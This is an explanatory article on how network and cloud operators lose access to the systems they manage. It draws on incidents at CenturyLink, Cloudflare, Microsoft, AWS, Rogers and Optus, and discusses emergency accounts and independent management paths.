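1. A router opens sessions with its neighbours and receives their routes and filtering rules, applying them as they arrive.
2. It reaches the faulty rule and starts discarding BGP traffic, so its sessions fail.
3. Once the sessions have ended, it discards what it learned through them, including the faulty rule.
4. BGP traffic can now pass, so the router reconnects, its neighbours send everything again, and it returns to the faulty rule.

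On the single server, a bad rule stays in place until someone removes it, but here each router automatically removed the rule and then fetched it again. Prince offered this loop as speculation, and Medina and Kesavan described the same sequence. CenturyLink has not published router logs to confirm it, but outside measurements are consistent with it. Prince noted that the volume of BGP updates across the internet rose from at most 2 megabytes every 15 minutes to more than 26, and stayed high throughout. A rule that blocked BGP permanently should have caused one burst of updates and then quiet. Medina and Kesavan also saw CenturyLink's routes change at regular intervals. Qrator's *(Yet another one) CenturyLink BGP incident and the blinking Internet* (2020) reports that the number of address blocks the main network announced fell from 13,478 to 1,691 within 15 minutes.

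Flowspec rules are withdrawn the same way they arrive, by a BGP message.

The message withdrawing this rule had to travel over the sessions that the rule kept breaking, and it had to compete with a growing backlog of other updates. Deleting the rule at its source should still have ended the loop eventually, because neighbours would then have stopped sending it. But the engineers first had to work out which rule was responsible and where it had entered the network.

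That search seems to have taken most of the time. BTW Media, summarising a copy of CenturyLink's notice to customers, reports that engineers identified the rule at around 14:00 UTC, nearly four hours after the outage began. At 14:14 they sent out a configuration change that made the routers reject the rule, and the network was stable by 15:10. The change evidently reached the routers, but CenturyLink did not explain how. Prince suggested that overloaded routers may have been hard to log in to. No published account shows how much of the four hours was due to lost access and how much to diagnosis.

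According to BTW Media's summary, CenturyLink had built its input screen to reject wildcards and had a second filter to stop a rule from blocking several addresses at once. A fault between the screen and the network equipment introduced the wildcard, and the second filter wrongly treated it as a single address. CenturyLink then shut down its Flowspec system for testing and changed the filter to reject wildcards.

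The outage also locked out CenturyLink's customers. When a carrier fails, a customer with a second carrier normally withdraws its routes from the first so that traffic arrives through the second. CenturyLink's routers were not processing the withdrawals and kept announcing the old routes. Medina and Kesavan's employer, ThousandEyes, withdrew its routes and even shut down its link to CenturyLink, but CenturyLink kept sending traffic towards the closed connection. Randy Bush, a veteran network engineer, complained on an operators' mailing list that CenturyLink's notice "completely ignores the stuck routes", which he considered the more damaging problem (Bush (2020), in *Major Level3 (CenturyLink) Issues*).

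Other carriers helped by disconnecting. At around 14:00, CenturyLink asked Telia, another large carrier, to cut its BGP connections so that CenturyLink's routers would have fewer updates to process. After the repair, CenturyLink warned that some customers might still have to reset their BGP sessions by hand, according to an update reproduced in *CenturyLink Outage Causing Internet Wide Problems* (Ullrich, 2020).

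### When the command covers its own channel

In each of these cases, the change affected the channel that carried it. The administrator's commands arrived as packets, and her new policy applied to all arriving packets. Datadog's patch came over the network and disabled networking on the machines that installed it, so a corrected patch could not have reached them the same way. CenturyLink distributed its rule over BGP, which the rule then blocked.

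A change can cut off the operator's connection without naming it. A default policy applies to SSH traffic when no other rule matches it, a wildcard matches BGP along with everything else, and systemd-networkd deleted a vital rule because it did not recognise it. Searching the commands for "port 22" or "BGP" would have missed all three. An operator has to work out what a change does to the traffic that carries her commands, including at each intermediate step.

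Even that may not be enough, because a change can also disable the machines that process it. Cloudflare's *Today's Outage Post Mortem* describes a Flowspec rule that the company wrote, more than seven years before CenturyLink's outage, to drop packets between 99,971 and 99,985 bytes long. Cloudflare's network allowed no packet longer than 4,470 bytes, so the rule should have matched nothing. Instead, the routers ran out of memory trying to process it and crashed.

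## What happens when the revoked credential is the one the repair needs?

An operator can lose access while the network still works if the server rejects her login or refuses her command. How she gets back in depends on whether someone deleted a secret, removed a permission or disabled the service that checks identities.

### A secret, a permission or the whole login service

Programs log in to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, with access keys. Each key has an identifier, which administrators can look up, and a secret, which AWS provides only when someone creates the key. According to AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM*, a customer who loses the secret must create a new key. A customer who has already reached the limit on keys must delete one first, and AWS warns administrators that they cannot recover a deleted key.

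A deleted key can't be restored, but an operator rarely needs the same key back, because a new one also gives her access. Only someone with authority over the account can create a new key, though, so if the deleted key was her only login, she can't do it herself.

AWS also lets customers deactivate a key without deleting it, so an administrator can reactivate it later. This helps someone who deactivates a colleague's key by mistake, but not someone who deactivates her only key, because she would have to log in to reactivate it.

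Removing a permission destroys nothing, and anyone who still has the right to grant it can quickly restore it. Removal becomes dangerous when nobody has that right. Microsoft Entra ID (formerly Azure Active Directory) handles logins for organisations that use Microsoft's cloud services, and its most powerful role is Global Administrator. Microsoft says Entra will not delete the last Global Administrator account. But if that account is synced from the organisation's on-site directory, someone can still delete or disable it there.

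An organisation can also lock itself out with every account intact. Many organisations make administrator roles "eligible", meaning the holder switches the role on when she needs it, sometimes with a colleague's approval. If approval is required and the organisation has not named any approvers, the administrators whose roles are currently active act as approvers. If every role is only eligible and none is switched on, nobody can approve a request, so no administrator can switch on her role.

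On 15 March 2021, a fault in Azure AD, Microsoft's identity service, shut out thousands of organisations at once. Azure AD signs the tokens it issues, and applications check the signatures against a list of keys that Microsoft publishes. Microsoft had marked one key "retain" for longer than usual to support a complex migration, but a bug caused the automated system that removes old keys to remove it anyway. Applications then stopped trusting tokens signed with that key.

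For some organisations, Teams, Exchange, SharePoint and Azure's administration portal all failed. Mackie (2021), in *What Happened with This Week's Azure AD Outage*, put the disruption at two hours or more. Microsoft's engineers could still reach the key information and rolled it back at 21:05 UTC, but customers' administrators, who had done nothing wrong, could only wait for that fix.

### Why the lockout can arrive late

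A token can hide a broken login until it expires, just as an open SSH session can hide a closed port. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* lists a lifetime of 15 minutes to 36 hours for temporary credentials, with a default of 12 hours. An administrator who breaks her own login at nine in the morning may notice nothing until the evening.

Removing a permission usually takes effect sooner on AWS than on systems that write permissions into the token, where a removed permission keeps working until the token expires. AWS checks the permissions behind a token at every request, according to its *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, so an unexpired token can become useless within a few minutes.

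Access changes take time to spread because large cloud services keep copies of their access rules on many servers. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* gives about two minutes for a typical policy change and several minutes to hours for a change in a group's membership. Removing someone from a group generally takes longer to spread than adding someone. If an administrator removes herself from a group and immediately tests her access, the test may well pass because her old membership is still in effect.

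Joe Leon, of the security company Aikido, measured this delay for Google's API keys, which programs use to call services such as Google Maps. He created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. His *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* reports that some servers rejected a deleted key within seconds while others accepted it for up to 23 minutes. Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes* reports a median of about 16 minutes over ten trials. Ten trials by a company that sells security products is modest evidence, but the test is easy to repeat. Until the deletion has reached every server, whether a request succeeds depends on which server handles it, so one successful request is little evidence that the next will succeed.

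### Cloudflare, 21 March 2025: an hour of false calm

R2 is Cloudflare's file storage service for other companies' applications. Customers' requests go to a program called the R2 Gateway, which uses a key to log in to the machines that hold the files. Engineers replace this key regularly as a precaution. They create a new key, install it in the gateway, delete the old one and then watch the dashboards for problems.

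*Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025* (Jones, 2025) describes how this routine failed. At 20:19 UTC, engineers ran the two commands that install the new key but left out the `--env production` option. The commands therefore used the default environment, and the key went to a development copy of the gateway. At 20:37 the engineers deleted the old key, which the production gateway was still using.

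The deletion took time to spread through the storage system, so service did not degrade until 21:38, an hour and a minute later. From then until 22:45, every file write failed, as did about 35 percent of reads. Fewer reads failed because Cloudflare keeps copies of popular files in a separate cache. Live video went down because it has to write files as it runs. Only about a quarter of requests for stored images succeeded.

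The gradual decline in availability also misled the engineers, who suspected that the new key was spreading too slowly. They created another key at 22:15 and installed it at 22:30, but again left out the option, so it went to the wrong copy. Six minutes later they found the mistake in the production gateway's release history, and by 22:45 they had installed the key correctly.

The gateway was locked out, but the engineers could still create and install keys, and once they knew the cause, the repair took only nine minutes. A program in the gateway's position can't restore its own access, because it can't log in to request a new key.

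Deactivating the old key before deleting it might have shortened the outage, if Cloudflare's storage system allows that. The engineers could have reactivated it when the alerts began at 21:45, before they understood the fault, although reactivation might also have taken time to spread. But they would have had to leave the key inactive for more than an hour before deleting it, because a shorter wait would have ended before anyone saw a problem.

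Cloudflare's gateway now logs the last characters of the identifier of the key it is using, and engineers must confirm that these match the new key before they delete the old one. This check is more direct than the dashboards, which could show only that customers' requests were succeeding. Those requests continued to succeed for an hour after the mistake.

### Cloudflare, 6 February 2025: a repair tool that needed the broken service

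Six weeks earlier, a Cloudflare employee had disabled the whole R2 Gateway service by mistake (Cloudflare, 2025). The employee was handling a report of a phishing site (a page that imitates another site to steal passwords) stored on R2, and meant to block only that site. Cloudflare's abuse system was not set up to recognise the company's own accounts, so it let the action through.

The employee's action at 08:12 UTC took effect about two minutes later, and every R2 operation began to fail. The engineers found the cause at 08:42. At 08:46 they tried to switch the gateway back on with Cloudflare's internal administration tool, but couldn't because the tool relied on R2. At 08:49 they turned to an operations team with lower-level access, and that team began re-enabling the gateway at 08:57. The R2 team triggered a redeployment at 09:09, and service returned by 09:13.

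| | 6 February | 21 March |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken action | 08:12 | 20:37 |
| Failures begin | 08:14 | 21:38 |
| Engineers find the cause | 08:42 | 22:36 |
| Service returns | 09:13 | 22:45 |
| Time to find the cause | 28 minutes | 58 minutes |
| Time from cause to repair | 31 minutes | 9 minutes |

Cloudflare's log for February has enough detail for a rough estimate of the time lost to the lockout, unlike the published accounts of the Facebook and CenturyLink outages. The operations team started work 11 minutes after the failed attempt with the tool, and the redeployment came 12 minutes later. A working tool might have saved most of that time, but the gateway would still have needed redeploying. The lockout therefore probably accounts for 11 to 23 of the 59 minutes.

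Re-enabling the gateway restored all the files that customers had stored on R2, but not all the traffic logs that Cloudflare delivers to customers. Those logs piled up while R2 was down until the system dropped some of them. Delivery jobs that wrote to R2 lost up to 13.6 percent of their data, and other jobs lost up to 4.5 percent.

Cloudflare's response focused on preventing a repeat of the mistake. It blocked the disabling of services in its own accounts, temporarily removed the action from the abuse team's interface, and planned to require a second person's approval. None of the measures it listed would make the administration tool independent of R2, although Cloudflare did not claim the list was complete. Amanbolat Balabekov, an engineer at Delivery Hero, pointed out this weakness in InfoQ's *How a Manual Remediation for a Phishing URL Took down Cloudflare R2*: "to recover the service,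 they need to use the service itself".

### An S3 bucket that denies everyone

Cloudflare had an operations team with deeper access than the people who first tried the repair. AWS provides something similar for customers who lock themselves out of their own storage. Its S3 service keeps files in containers called buckets, and a bucket's owner can attach a policy, a set of rules about who may do what. This policy shuts everyone out:

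```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Principal": "*",
    "Action": "s3:*",
    "Resource": [
      "arn:aws:s3:::example-bucket",
      "arn:aws:s3:::example-bucket/*"
    ]
  }]
}
```

The asterisk after `Principal` means the rule applies to everybody. `s3:*` covers every S3 action, including reading, replacing and deleting the policy. The first `Resource` line refers to the bucket and the second to the files inside it. Without the first line, nobody could open the files, but an administrator could still repair the policy, because changing a policy is an action on the bucket. AWS refuses any request that a rule denies, whatever other rules allow, so this policy also stops administrators who have full permissions.

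A more natural way to make the mistake is to get a condition wrong. An administrator might try to deny everyone except people connecting from the office's network addresses, but mistype the addresses. AWS's *How do I regain access to my Amazon S3 bucket* advises her to find out what the condition requires and meet it, for example by connecting from an address on the list. She can no longer read the policy from the bucket, but she can usually find a copy in CloudTrail, AWS's log of account activity, which keeps 90 days of searchable history.

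If an S3 bucket policy allows access only under a condition that nobody can meet, the administrator needs the root user, the most powerful identity in an AWS account, to repair it. According to AWS's *PutBucketPolicy*, the root user of the account that owns the bucket can read, replace and delete the policy even if the policy denies the root user access. The exception covers only those three actions, so the root user has to repair the policy before opening any files. AWS made the exception to keep owners from locking themselves out by accident. S3 also has a setting that callers use to confirm that they intend to give up their own right to change the policy. AWS support staff cannot change a customer's policy, for security and privacy reasons.

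The exception helps only if somebody can act as the root user. A large company may have hundreds of AWS accounts, which it groups under a central management account through AWS Organizations. Each of the other accounts used to need its own root password, and ideally a second login factor, and somebody had to keep them all secure for years in case of a rare emergency.

AWS (2024) announced an alternative on 15 November 2024. An administrator in the management account, or in another account chosen for the purpose, starts a root session in the account that owns the locked bucket. AWS limits the session to 15 minutes and a single kind of task, so a session for unlocking buckets can't also change passwords. The administrator can delete the faulty policy, and the bucket's owner then writes a new one. If the policy contains other rules worth keeping, the administrator can instead read and edit it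 during the session. A company can automate the process so that approving a support ticket starts the session.

Removing root credentials from member accounts eliminates many dangerous passwords, but it also makes recovery depend on central administrators. By default, AWS now creates accounts in an organisation without root credentials, so the owner of a new account can't sign in as root to recover it. Central root access must already be switched on, and somebody must still have the specific permission to start a root session. Organisation-wide policies also apply during that session, and a badly written one can block even the root user from changing a bucket policy. The management account still needs a root user with a working login.

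AWS has begun to give some of that power back to individual owners. In a new version of its service, available to a limited number of customers, a project's owner can remove a deny-all bucket policy herself, but other team members cannot.

### Emergency accounts

Organisations prepare for lost logins with break-glass access, an emergency account or procedure kept for use when normal login fails. Microsoft advises every organisation on Entra to create at least two emergency accounts, each with the Global Administrator role. It recommends keeping these accounts only in its cloud, so they still work if the organisation's own directory or an outside login provider fails.

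Microsoft wants these accounts exempted from several controls that apply to everyone else. Most importantly, administrators should exclude them from any Conditional Access policy that blocks or restricts sign-in. Conditional Access is Entra's system of rules about how, and from what devices, people may log in. A rule that accepts only company-approved laptops is normally sensible, but it would lock out an administrator who has only a borrowed laptop in an emergency. The accounts' roles should also be permanently active, which avoids the deadlock over approvals, and their credentials must not expire or be removed in an automatic clean-up of unused accounts.

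Emergency accounts are not exempt from multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, or a method that combines the two. Microsoft requires it for all accounts that use its administration portals, and this requirement works separately from Conditional Access, according to an answer on Microsoft's website. For emergency accounts, Microsoft recommends a passkey stored on a physical security key, and advises against using the same method as the normal administrator accounts. If all the administrators approve logins on their phones, a mobile network failure can lock them all out, but a security key in a safe will still work.

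The accounts are powerful and lightly restricted, so Microsoft recommends alerting other administrators by email or text message at every sign-in and reviewing afterwards whether the cause was a drill, an emergency or misuse. It also recommends testing the accounts at least every 90 days and whenever the IT team changes. It advises keeping the credentials in fireproof safes in separate places, where several people can get to them.

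The regular tests matter because a later change can undo the exemption. An administrator who writes a new Conditional Access rule and forgets to exclude the emergency accounts locks them out along with everyone else. Putting the accounts in a group that every rule excludes reduces the risk, but somebody still has to remember to exclude the group from each new rule. Between tests, the organisation knows only that the accounts worked last quarter.

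An emergency account also depends on Entra, so it probably wouldn't have helped customers in March 2021, when the fault lay in the tokens that the login service issued. Microsoft advises organisations to keep separate emergency access for their on-site systems, so that the failure of one login service doesn't cut off both cloud and on-site systems.

### Cutting access on purpose

The usual advice is to revoke a stolen credential quickly. A thief with an administrator's key has the administrator's access and can copy data or create new logins. Nobody can take back copied data, but a lockout ends once someone restores access, which favours revoking early even if that causes an outage. The argument is weaker where an outage could also do permanent harm, as it might in a hospital.

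During an intrusion, the responder wants to lock out only the thief. Cutting off access is safe for her if she can reverse it afterwards and the thief cannot. This is difficult because the thief is using a credential that belongs to someone in the organisation, possibly the responder herself.

If a thief has copied only a temporary token, the responder can follow AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* and add a rule that denies all access to tokens issued before a chosen time. Legitimate users lose a few minutes at most, because they can log in again and get new tokens, but the thief has no password or key to log in with. A thief who has also stolen a password or key can get another token, so the responder must replace that login too.

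Revoking access more broadly is more dangerous. In AWS, people and programs often share a role, a set of permissions they take on temporarily. Denying everything to the role blocks the thief and everyone else who uses it, possibly including the responder. AWS advises checking who else a policy applies to before editing it, and describes narrower rules that block one person's sessions without blocking the role's other users.

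One of these narrower rules can easily become a lockout. AWS tells administrators to keep a stolen login out of a bucket by writing a rule that denies everyone and adding a condition that limits it to that login. A responder who leaves out the condition in a hurry may create the deny-all policy that only the root user can remove. AWS's help page on locked buckets lists a missing condition among the causes.

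An account's administrators can't change its root user's permissions. This lets an owner use root to recover from her own bad policy, but it also helps a thief who has obtained the root password. Because those permissions can't be changed, AWS advises customers not to create certain temporary credentials while signed in as root.

Before she revokes anything, the responder needs a login, a computer and a network route that the cut will not affect and that the thief probably does not control. If she isolates the compromised machine from the network while logged in to it, she loses her own session too. She also needs to know which programs use the stolen key. If there is time, she should install a new key in each and confirm that it works before revoking the old one. This step went wrong at Cloudflare in March. If the thief is active, she may have to revoke the key first and accept that those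 programs will stop.

After cutting off a stolen credential, she should assume that the thief still has access until the change has spread. Leon points out that someone holding a deleted Google key can keep sending requests until one reaches a server that has not yet received the change. She also shouldn't restore access too soon. AWS has a standard policy for quarantining compromised keys and tells customers to leave it in place until they have finished every step of the clean-up.

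### When software does the cutting

Attackers can move faster than people can respond, so some security products cut access automatically. Microsoft Defender XDR, which monitors an organisation's accounts, email and devices, has a feature called automatic attack disruption. According to Microsoft, it can suspend an account that appears compromised, or contain a device by blocking its communication with other devices.

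Microsoft says that an organisation's security team can undo all of these actions. Its *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that staff do this from a web page called the Action center, where they can re-enable an account or release a device. But they have to log in to that page, so if the software has disabled the accounts of everyone with permission to use it, the whole team is locked out. An attacker who could make administrators' accounts look compromised might cause this deliberately.

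Administrators can keep the credentials a repair needs from being revoked by exempting accounts in advance. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* describes how someone with at least the Security Administrator role can exclude user accounts and IP addresses, and set groups of devices to receive no automatic response. Microsoft advises against exclusions because they make attack disruption less effective against serious attacks. An organisation can also turn the feature off, but only by opening a support case, and Microsoft considers that riskier still.

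Exempting every administrator would prevent revocation of the accounts that an attacker most wants to steal. Exempting only the emergency accounts seems a better compromise because they should rarely be used and, if the organisation follows Microsoft's advice, each sign-in alerts other people, who can respond by hand.

However, Defender for Identity, the part of the product that suspends accounts, also acts on custom detections. According to Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions*, the exclusions do not apply to responses that custom detections trigger. A custom detection can therefore still suspend an exempted emergency account unless the administrator builds the same exception into the detection.

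## Why does a separate management path matter, and why can it fail too?

An emergency account helps an engineer only if she can reach a login page. When a change takes down the network between her and the equipment, she also needs a separate, out-of-band path. Facebook had one in October 2021, and it failed along with the main network. Whether such a path works in an outage depends mostly on how much it shares with the main network, and people often learn how much that is only after both have failed.

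### Six ways in, and what each one needs

The oldest separate management path is the serial console. Most routers have a serial port, a socket that takes typed commands over a cable without using addresses or routes. An engineer in the same room can plug in a laptop. To use the port from elsewhere, a company installs a console server, a box with cables to the serial ports of nearby machines and its own network connection. The serial cable will carry commands to a router that has lost every route, but an engineer elsewhere can't reach the console server if its connection runs through that same router.

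Most business servers also contain a management controller, a small second computer that runs whenever the server has power, even if the server itself has crashed. An administrator can use it to restart the server, see its screen and reinstall its software. The controller usually has its own network socket, and somebody has to connect that socket to a network that will still be up during an outage.

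Large operators join their console servers and controllers into a separate management network. Even if that network has its own routers, its cables may leave the building through the same duct as the main network's, and it may share the main network's power supply or rely on the company's ordinary DNS and login servers.

A line from another carrier avoids the operator's own network. It can be a second internet connection or just a SIM card. Carriers rent capacity from one another, though, so lines from two companies may run through the same cable.

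People who rent servers have the provider's console, which a firewall mistake cannot block. They still need to log in to the provider's website to use it, and many companies have their staff do that through the company's own login service. If that service runs on the affected servers, staff can't reach the console either.

Finally, someone can go to the machine. They can reach it without a network, but they need transport, a way through the doors, a password that works without checking with a central server, and someone to explain what to do. The explanation usually comes by phone, which may not work if the failed network belongs to a phone company.

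### Rogers, 8 July 2022

Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecoms companies, lost its mobile, home internet and telephone services across the country early on 8 July 2022. The outage affected more than 12 million customers and lasted until 7:00 the next morning. The industry regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), commissioned an outside review, Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024). The published version leaves out material Rogers considered confidential, including much of the detail about its management network.

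Rogers carried its mobile and fixed-line traffic through a single core, a set of central routers. Distribution routers connected the core to the rest of the network. At 4:43 a.m. Eastern time, during the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade to the core, staff cleaning up the distribution routers' configuration deleted a filter.

The filter had controlled which routes the distribution routers passed inwards. Routers inside a company's own network often exchange routes through Open Shortest Path First (OSPF) rather than BGP. Without the filter, the distribution routers copied the full internet routing table from BGP into OSPF and sent it to the core routers. Rogers had not limited how many routes the core routers would accept, so they ran out of memory and processing power and crashed. The first ones began failing within two minutes, and by 4:58 the core was no longer carrying traffic.

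Rogers had a risk-rating procedure that should have caught the mistake. It rated the first change in the series as high risk and later ones as medium. But its algorithm lowered a change's rating when earlier changes had succeeded, and by the sixth phase the rating had dropped to low, so staff could skip laboratory testing, senior approval and closer scrutiny. The earlier successes were weak evidence that the sixth phase was safe, because removing a filter that holds back the internet's routing table is dangerous however well the previous steps went. Xona Partners wrote that the industry normally treats such a change as high risk, and that the algorithm Rogers has since adopted would have rated it that way.

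Rogers staff could have undone the change from the first minute by restoring the filter and restarting the core routers. But Rogers ran its management network over the core, so remote employees could not log in to any of the equipment. The network operations centre, from which Rogers monitors the whole system, had no connection from another carrier. Staff also relied on Rogers phones and home internet to reach one another, so the company had trouble assembling the people it needed.

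| Time since the deletion | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:02 | Core routers begin to fail |
| 0:47 | The incident manager opens a conference call |
| 1:17 | The chief technology officer alerts his counterparts at the rival carriers Bell and Telus and warns of possible cyberattacks |
| 2:07 | Staff reach the operations centre |
| 3:56 | Rogers notifies the companies that run the 911 emergency service |
| about 5:00 | Rogers sends rival carriers' SIM cards to remote sites |
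| about 14:00 | Engineers identify the cause |
| 15:49 | The first customers regain service |

Rogers told the regulator that it could not warn the 911 companies earlier because its operations centre had no connectivity. Xona Partners replied that the warning did not have to come from the operations centre.

Finding the cause took about 14 hours because the engineers could not at first get the error logs from the failed routers, and because Rogers had made several changes in the same maintenance window, two of which were plausible causes. The technicians concentrated on the core routers, which had crashed, and overlooked the distribution routers that were flooding them.

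The first customers regained service less than two hours after the engineers found the cause. That suggests the loss of access prolonged the outage more by making the cause hard to find than by delaying the undo. A working management path would have let the engineers read the logs from the start. They would still have had to work out which of the night's changes to suspect, but logs showing a flood of routes would surely have narrowed the choice.

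Rogers' emergency drills before July 2022 had not revealed that key staff lacked SIM cards from other carriers or that the operations centre depended on the network it was supposed to manage. Xona Partners took this as a sign that nobody had properly practised the disaster plan, and recommended exercises that go beyond discussing a scenario.

Since then Rogers has built a management network with its own core, distribution and access layers. At some locations, lines from other companies connect directly to the console equipment, so an engineer can reach a router's serial port without using any part of the Rogers network. The operations centre and other important sites have internet connections from other providers, and everyone on the incident and crisis teams has a SIM card from another carrier. The company was also considering satellite links for its most important locations.

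Rogers said in July 2025 that it had fully implemented every measure Xona Partners recommended, and in July 2026 that the measures were still working, according to summaries of its letters in *General Information*, the CRTC's public file on the case. Xona Partners judged the measures satisfactory based mainly on documents and meetings with Rogers staff.

Rogers was also splitting its core into separate mobile and fixed-line cores, at a planned cost of $261 million. In *Telecom*, a letter from the regulator's staff, Baggley (2025) noted that work to strengthen the core would continue in 2026 and asked for a progress report by 10 July 2026. With two cores, a similar mistake would affect only one kind of service, unless Rogers made it on both at once.

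### Optus, 8 November 2023

Optus, Australia's second-largest telecoms company, had a similar outage sixteen months later, but no change by its own staff caused it. Singtel, a company in Optus's corporate group, was upgrading software at an internet exchange, where networks swap traffic and routes. As a result, Optus received its routes through a different Singtel router, and received far more of them than usual. The extra routes spread through Optus's network until about 90 of its routers across Australia reached a preset safety limit and disconnected themselves from the core.

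Rogers' routers had crashed because they had no limit on incoming routes. Optus's routers did have a limit, and it took them offline. Operators can set a router at its limit to ignore extra routes or to cut the connection they arrive on. Cutting the connection protects the router but may leave engineers unable to reach it, whereas ignoring the extra routes leaves it reachable. The limits on Optus's routers were the manufacturer's default settings, according to the company's submission to a parliamentary inquiry, as reported in iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings*. The chief executive, Kelly Bayer Rosmarin, told the inquiry that her team had not known about this failsafe.

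Nobody at Optus made the change, so the event does not count as a self-locking action, but the engineers were in much the same position as those at Rogers. They could not restart the routers remotely while the network was down, so staff had to go to 14 sites around the country. They rebooted around 100 devices, according to evidence in the Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*. Optus's submission called this a "brute force resuscitation", as quoted in InDaily Queensland's *Optus boss reveals deadly secret* (2023).

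The outage began at 4:05 a.m. For the first six hours, 150 engineers and technicians investigated six possible causes at once, including an attack and a fault in Optus's own overnight work. They reversed that work, but it had no effect. At 10:21 they found that resetting the routers' connections restored service. Optus declared the outage over at 4 p.m., so the repair took nearly as long as the search for a fix. It is unclear how much of the repair time was spent on travel, because the engineers also restored traffic slowly to avoid overloading the mobile network.

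Lambo Kanagaratnam, Optus's managing director of networks, told the inquiry that the company had rehearsed losing the whole of Western Australia, but never the whole country. Reuters' *Australian telco Optus tells lawmakers it had no plan to address total outage* (2023) reports that Optus thought a nationwide shutdown would not happen because the network had alternative connections. A failed exchange affected only its own customers, each exchange had spare routers, and traffic could switch to another part of the country. But all of these protections needed the core network and its edge routers to be working, as Kanagaratnam explained in iTnews' *Optus had not contemplated an outage as big as November 8*.

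Some Optus staff had SIM cards that worked on other networks, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Risk and resiliency*, so Optus was better placed than Rogers to keep its staff in contact with each other. In April 2024, the Australian government accepted a government review's recommendation that operators be required to have remote access to their network management tools when the core fails.

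### What a shared cause does to the odds

Optus had spare routers that could take over from one another, but they all disconnected together because they had the same limit and received the same routes.

Suppose a company has two access paths to its equipment that fail independently, the first in 1% of incidents and the second in 2%. Both fail in 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 of incidents, or 2 in every 10,000.

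Now suppose both paths use the same login service, and that service is down in 0.5% of incidents. Let $a$ and $b$ be the rates at which the paths fail for their own reasons, and $q$ the rate of the shared failure. Both paths fail if the login service is down, or if it is up and each path happens to fail separately:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = q + (1-q)ab = 0.005 + 0.995 \times 0.0002 \approx 0.0052$$

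That is about 0.52%, or 52 incidents in 10,000, which is 26 times as many. The shared failure is rarer than the separate faults of either path, but it causes almost all of the cases in which the company cannot get in by either path.

The risk is higher for an engineer already in trouble, because she turns to the second path when the first has failed. If the paths were independent, the second would be down 2% of the time she needed it. With the shared login service, the first path fails in about 1.5% of incidents and both fail in 0.52%, so the second is down in roughly 35% of the cases where she needs it. On an ordinary day, with the login service up, the second path would still work in 98 out of 100 tests.

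The same formula shows which improvements are worth paying for:

| Improvement | All paths fail in |
|---|---|
| None | 0.52% of incidents |
| Make the second path ten times more reliable | 0.50% |
| Add a third path that uses the same login service and fails by itself in 5% of incidents | 0.50% |
| Halve the failures of the login service | 0.27% |
| Add a third path that does not use the login service and fails in 5% of incidents | 0.026% |

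A third path that shares nothing with the others reduces the risk twentyfold even if it is rather unreliable, but a very reliable one behind the same login barely reduces it. A crude backup is therefore worth keeping, such as a mobile modem attached to a serial port, with the password in a safe.

The percentages are invented. Real ones would be hard to get, particularly for $q$, because a shared cause may never have occurred before it takes everything down. Optus's reviews had not identified the simultaneous shutdown as a risk, so any estimate based on them would have put $q$ at about zero. An operator has to go through what each path needs, including routes, names, logins and tools, and look for anything they share, because measuring more carefully won't solve this problem.

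### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025: a login page behind the outage

Some shared causes are hard to spot because the dependency has no obvious connection to access. In Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025, the login page had such a dependency.

Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traced the outage to a change in database permissions. The change caused a query that builds a file for Cloudflare's bot-detection system to return duplicate rows. The file normally described about 60 features of web traffic, but the duplicates pushed it past 200, the most that the software reading it could accept. From about 11:20 UTC, the software that handles customers' traffic crashed as it received the file.

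A company whose website was showing errors might have wanted to change its Cloudflare settings, for instance to send visitors around Cloudflare to its own servers. The dashboard, the website where customers change these settings, was mostly still working. But its login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's tool for checking that a visitor is human, and Turnstile had gone down with the rest of the network. Customers who had already logged in and programs with their own access tokens could still make changes, but everyone else was unable to log in.

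Logins recovered at about 13:10, after engineers routed a storage service that the dashboard needs around the failing software. Engineers repaired the main fault at 14:30, but logins began to fail again ten minutes later. So many people were trying to log in, some repeatedly, that they overloaded the dashboard until about 15:30. This was another shared cause of failure, since any access path may fail from load alone when many locked-out people try it at once.

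The outage also disrupted Access, a Cloudflare product that other companies use to check their employees' identities. Most new logins through it failed until 13:05, though existing sessions continued. A company that had put its own emergency tools behind Access, perhaps for good security reasons, would have lost them for an hour and a half because of a faulty file at Cloudflare.

Cloudflare kept its status page, where it tells customers about outages, completely separate from its own network. The page coincidentally went down that day too, and some engineers took this as a sign that somebody was attacking both systems. Such coincidences are rare, so when two separate systems both fail, an operator has more reason to suspect an attack.

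Cloudflare's own staff also had trouble getting in. In *Code Orange* (2025), its December 2025 announcement of a programme to make its network more resilient, the company acknowledged that its security systems had kept team members from the tools they needed for the repair during the November outage and a shorter one on 5 December. Circular dependencies had also slowed them down, because some internal systems had become unavailable. The company thought it was right to protect customers' data by keeping its tools behind strict login checks, but that those checks had slowed the repair too much.

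The programme finished in 2026. Cloudflare explained that it protects its infrastructure with its own login products, so an outage of those products can remove the means of repairing them. Before the programme, only a handful of people had break-glass access, and it covered few tools. Engineers reviewed the tools they need for monitoring, debugging and making changes, and built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 important services. On 7 April 2026, more than 200 of them practised using these backups in a drill.

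These steps address the right problem, but Cloudflare has given few details about how well they work. Its account does not name the 18 services, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include the administration tool that failed in February 2025 because it relied on R2. Cloudflare also did not report what went wrong in the drill, and it would be unusual for everything to work in an exercise of that size. Opening the emergency route to more people also adds risk, since an attacker could impersonate any of them.

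### Testing a recovery with the dependencies removed

Cloudflare's engineers audited their tools to look for dependencies. An audit can find the dependencies that people remember or that are plain in the code. Meta has built a system called BellJar that tries to find the others before an incident by running the recovery in a deliberately broken environment.

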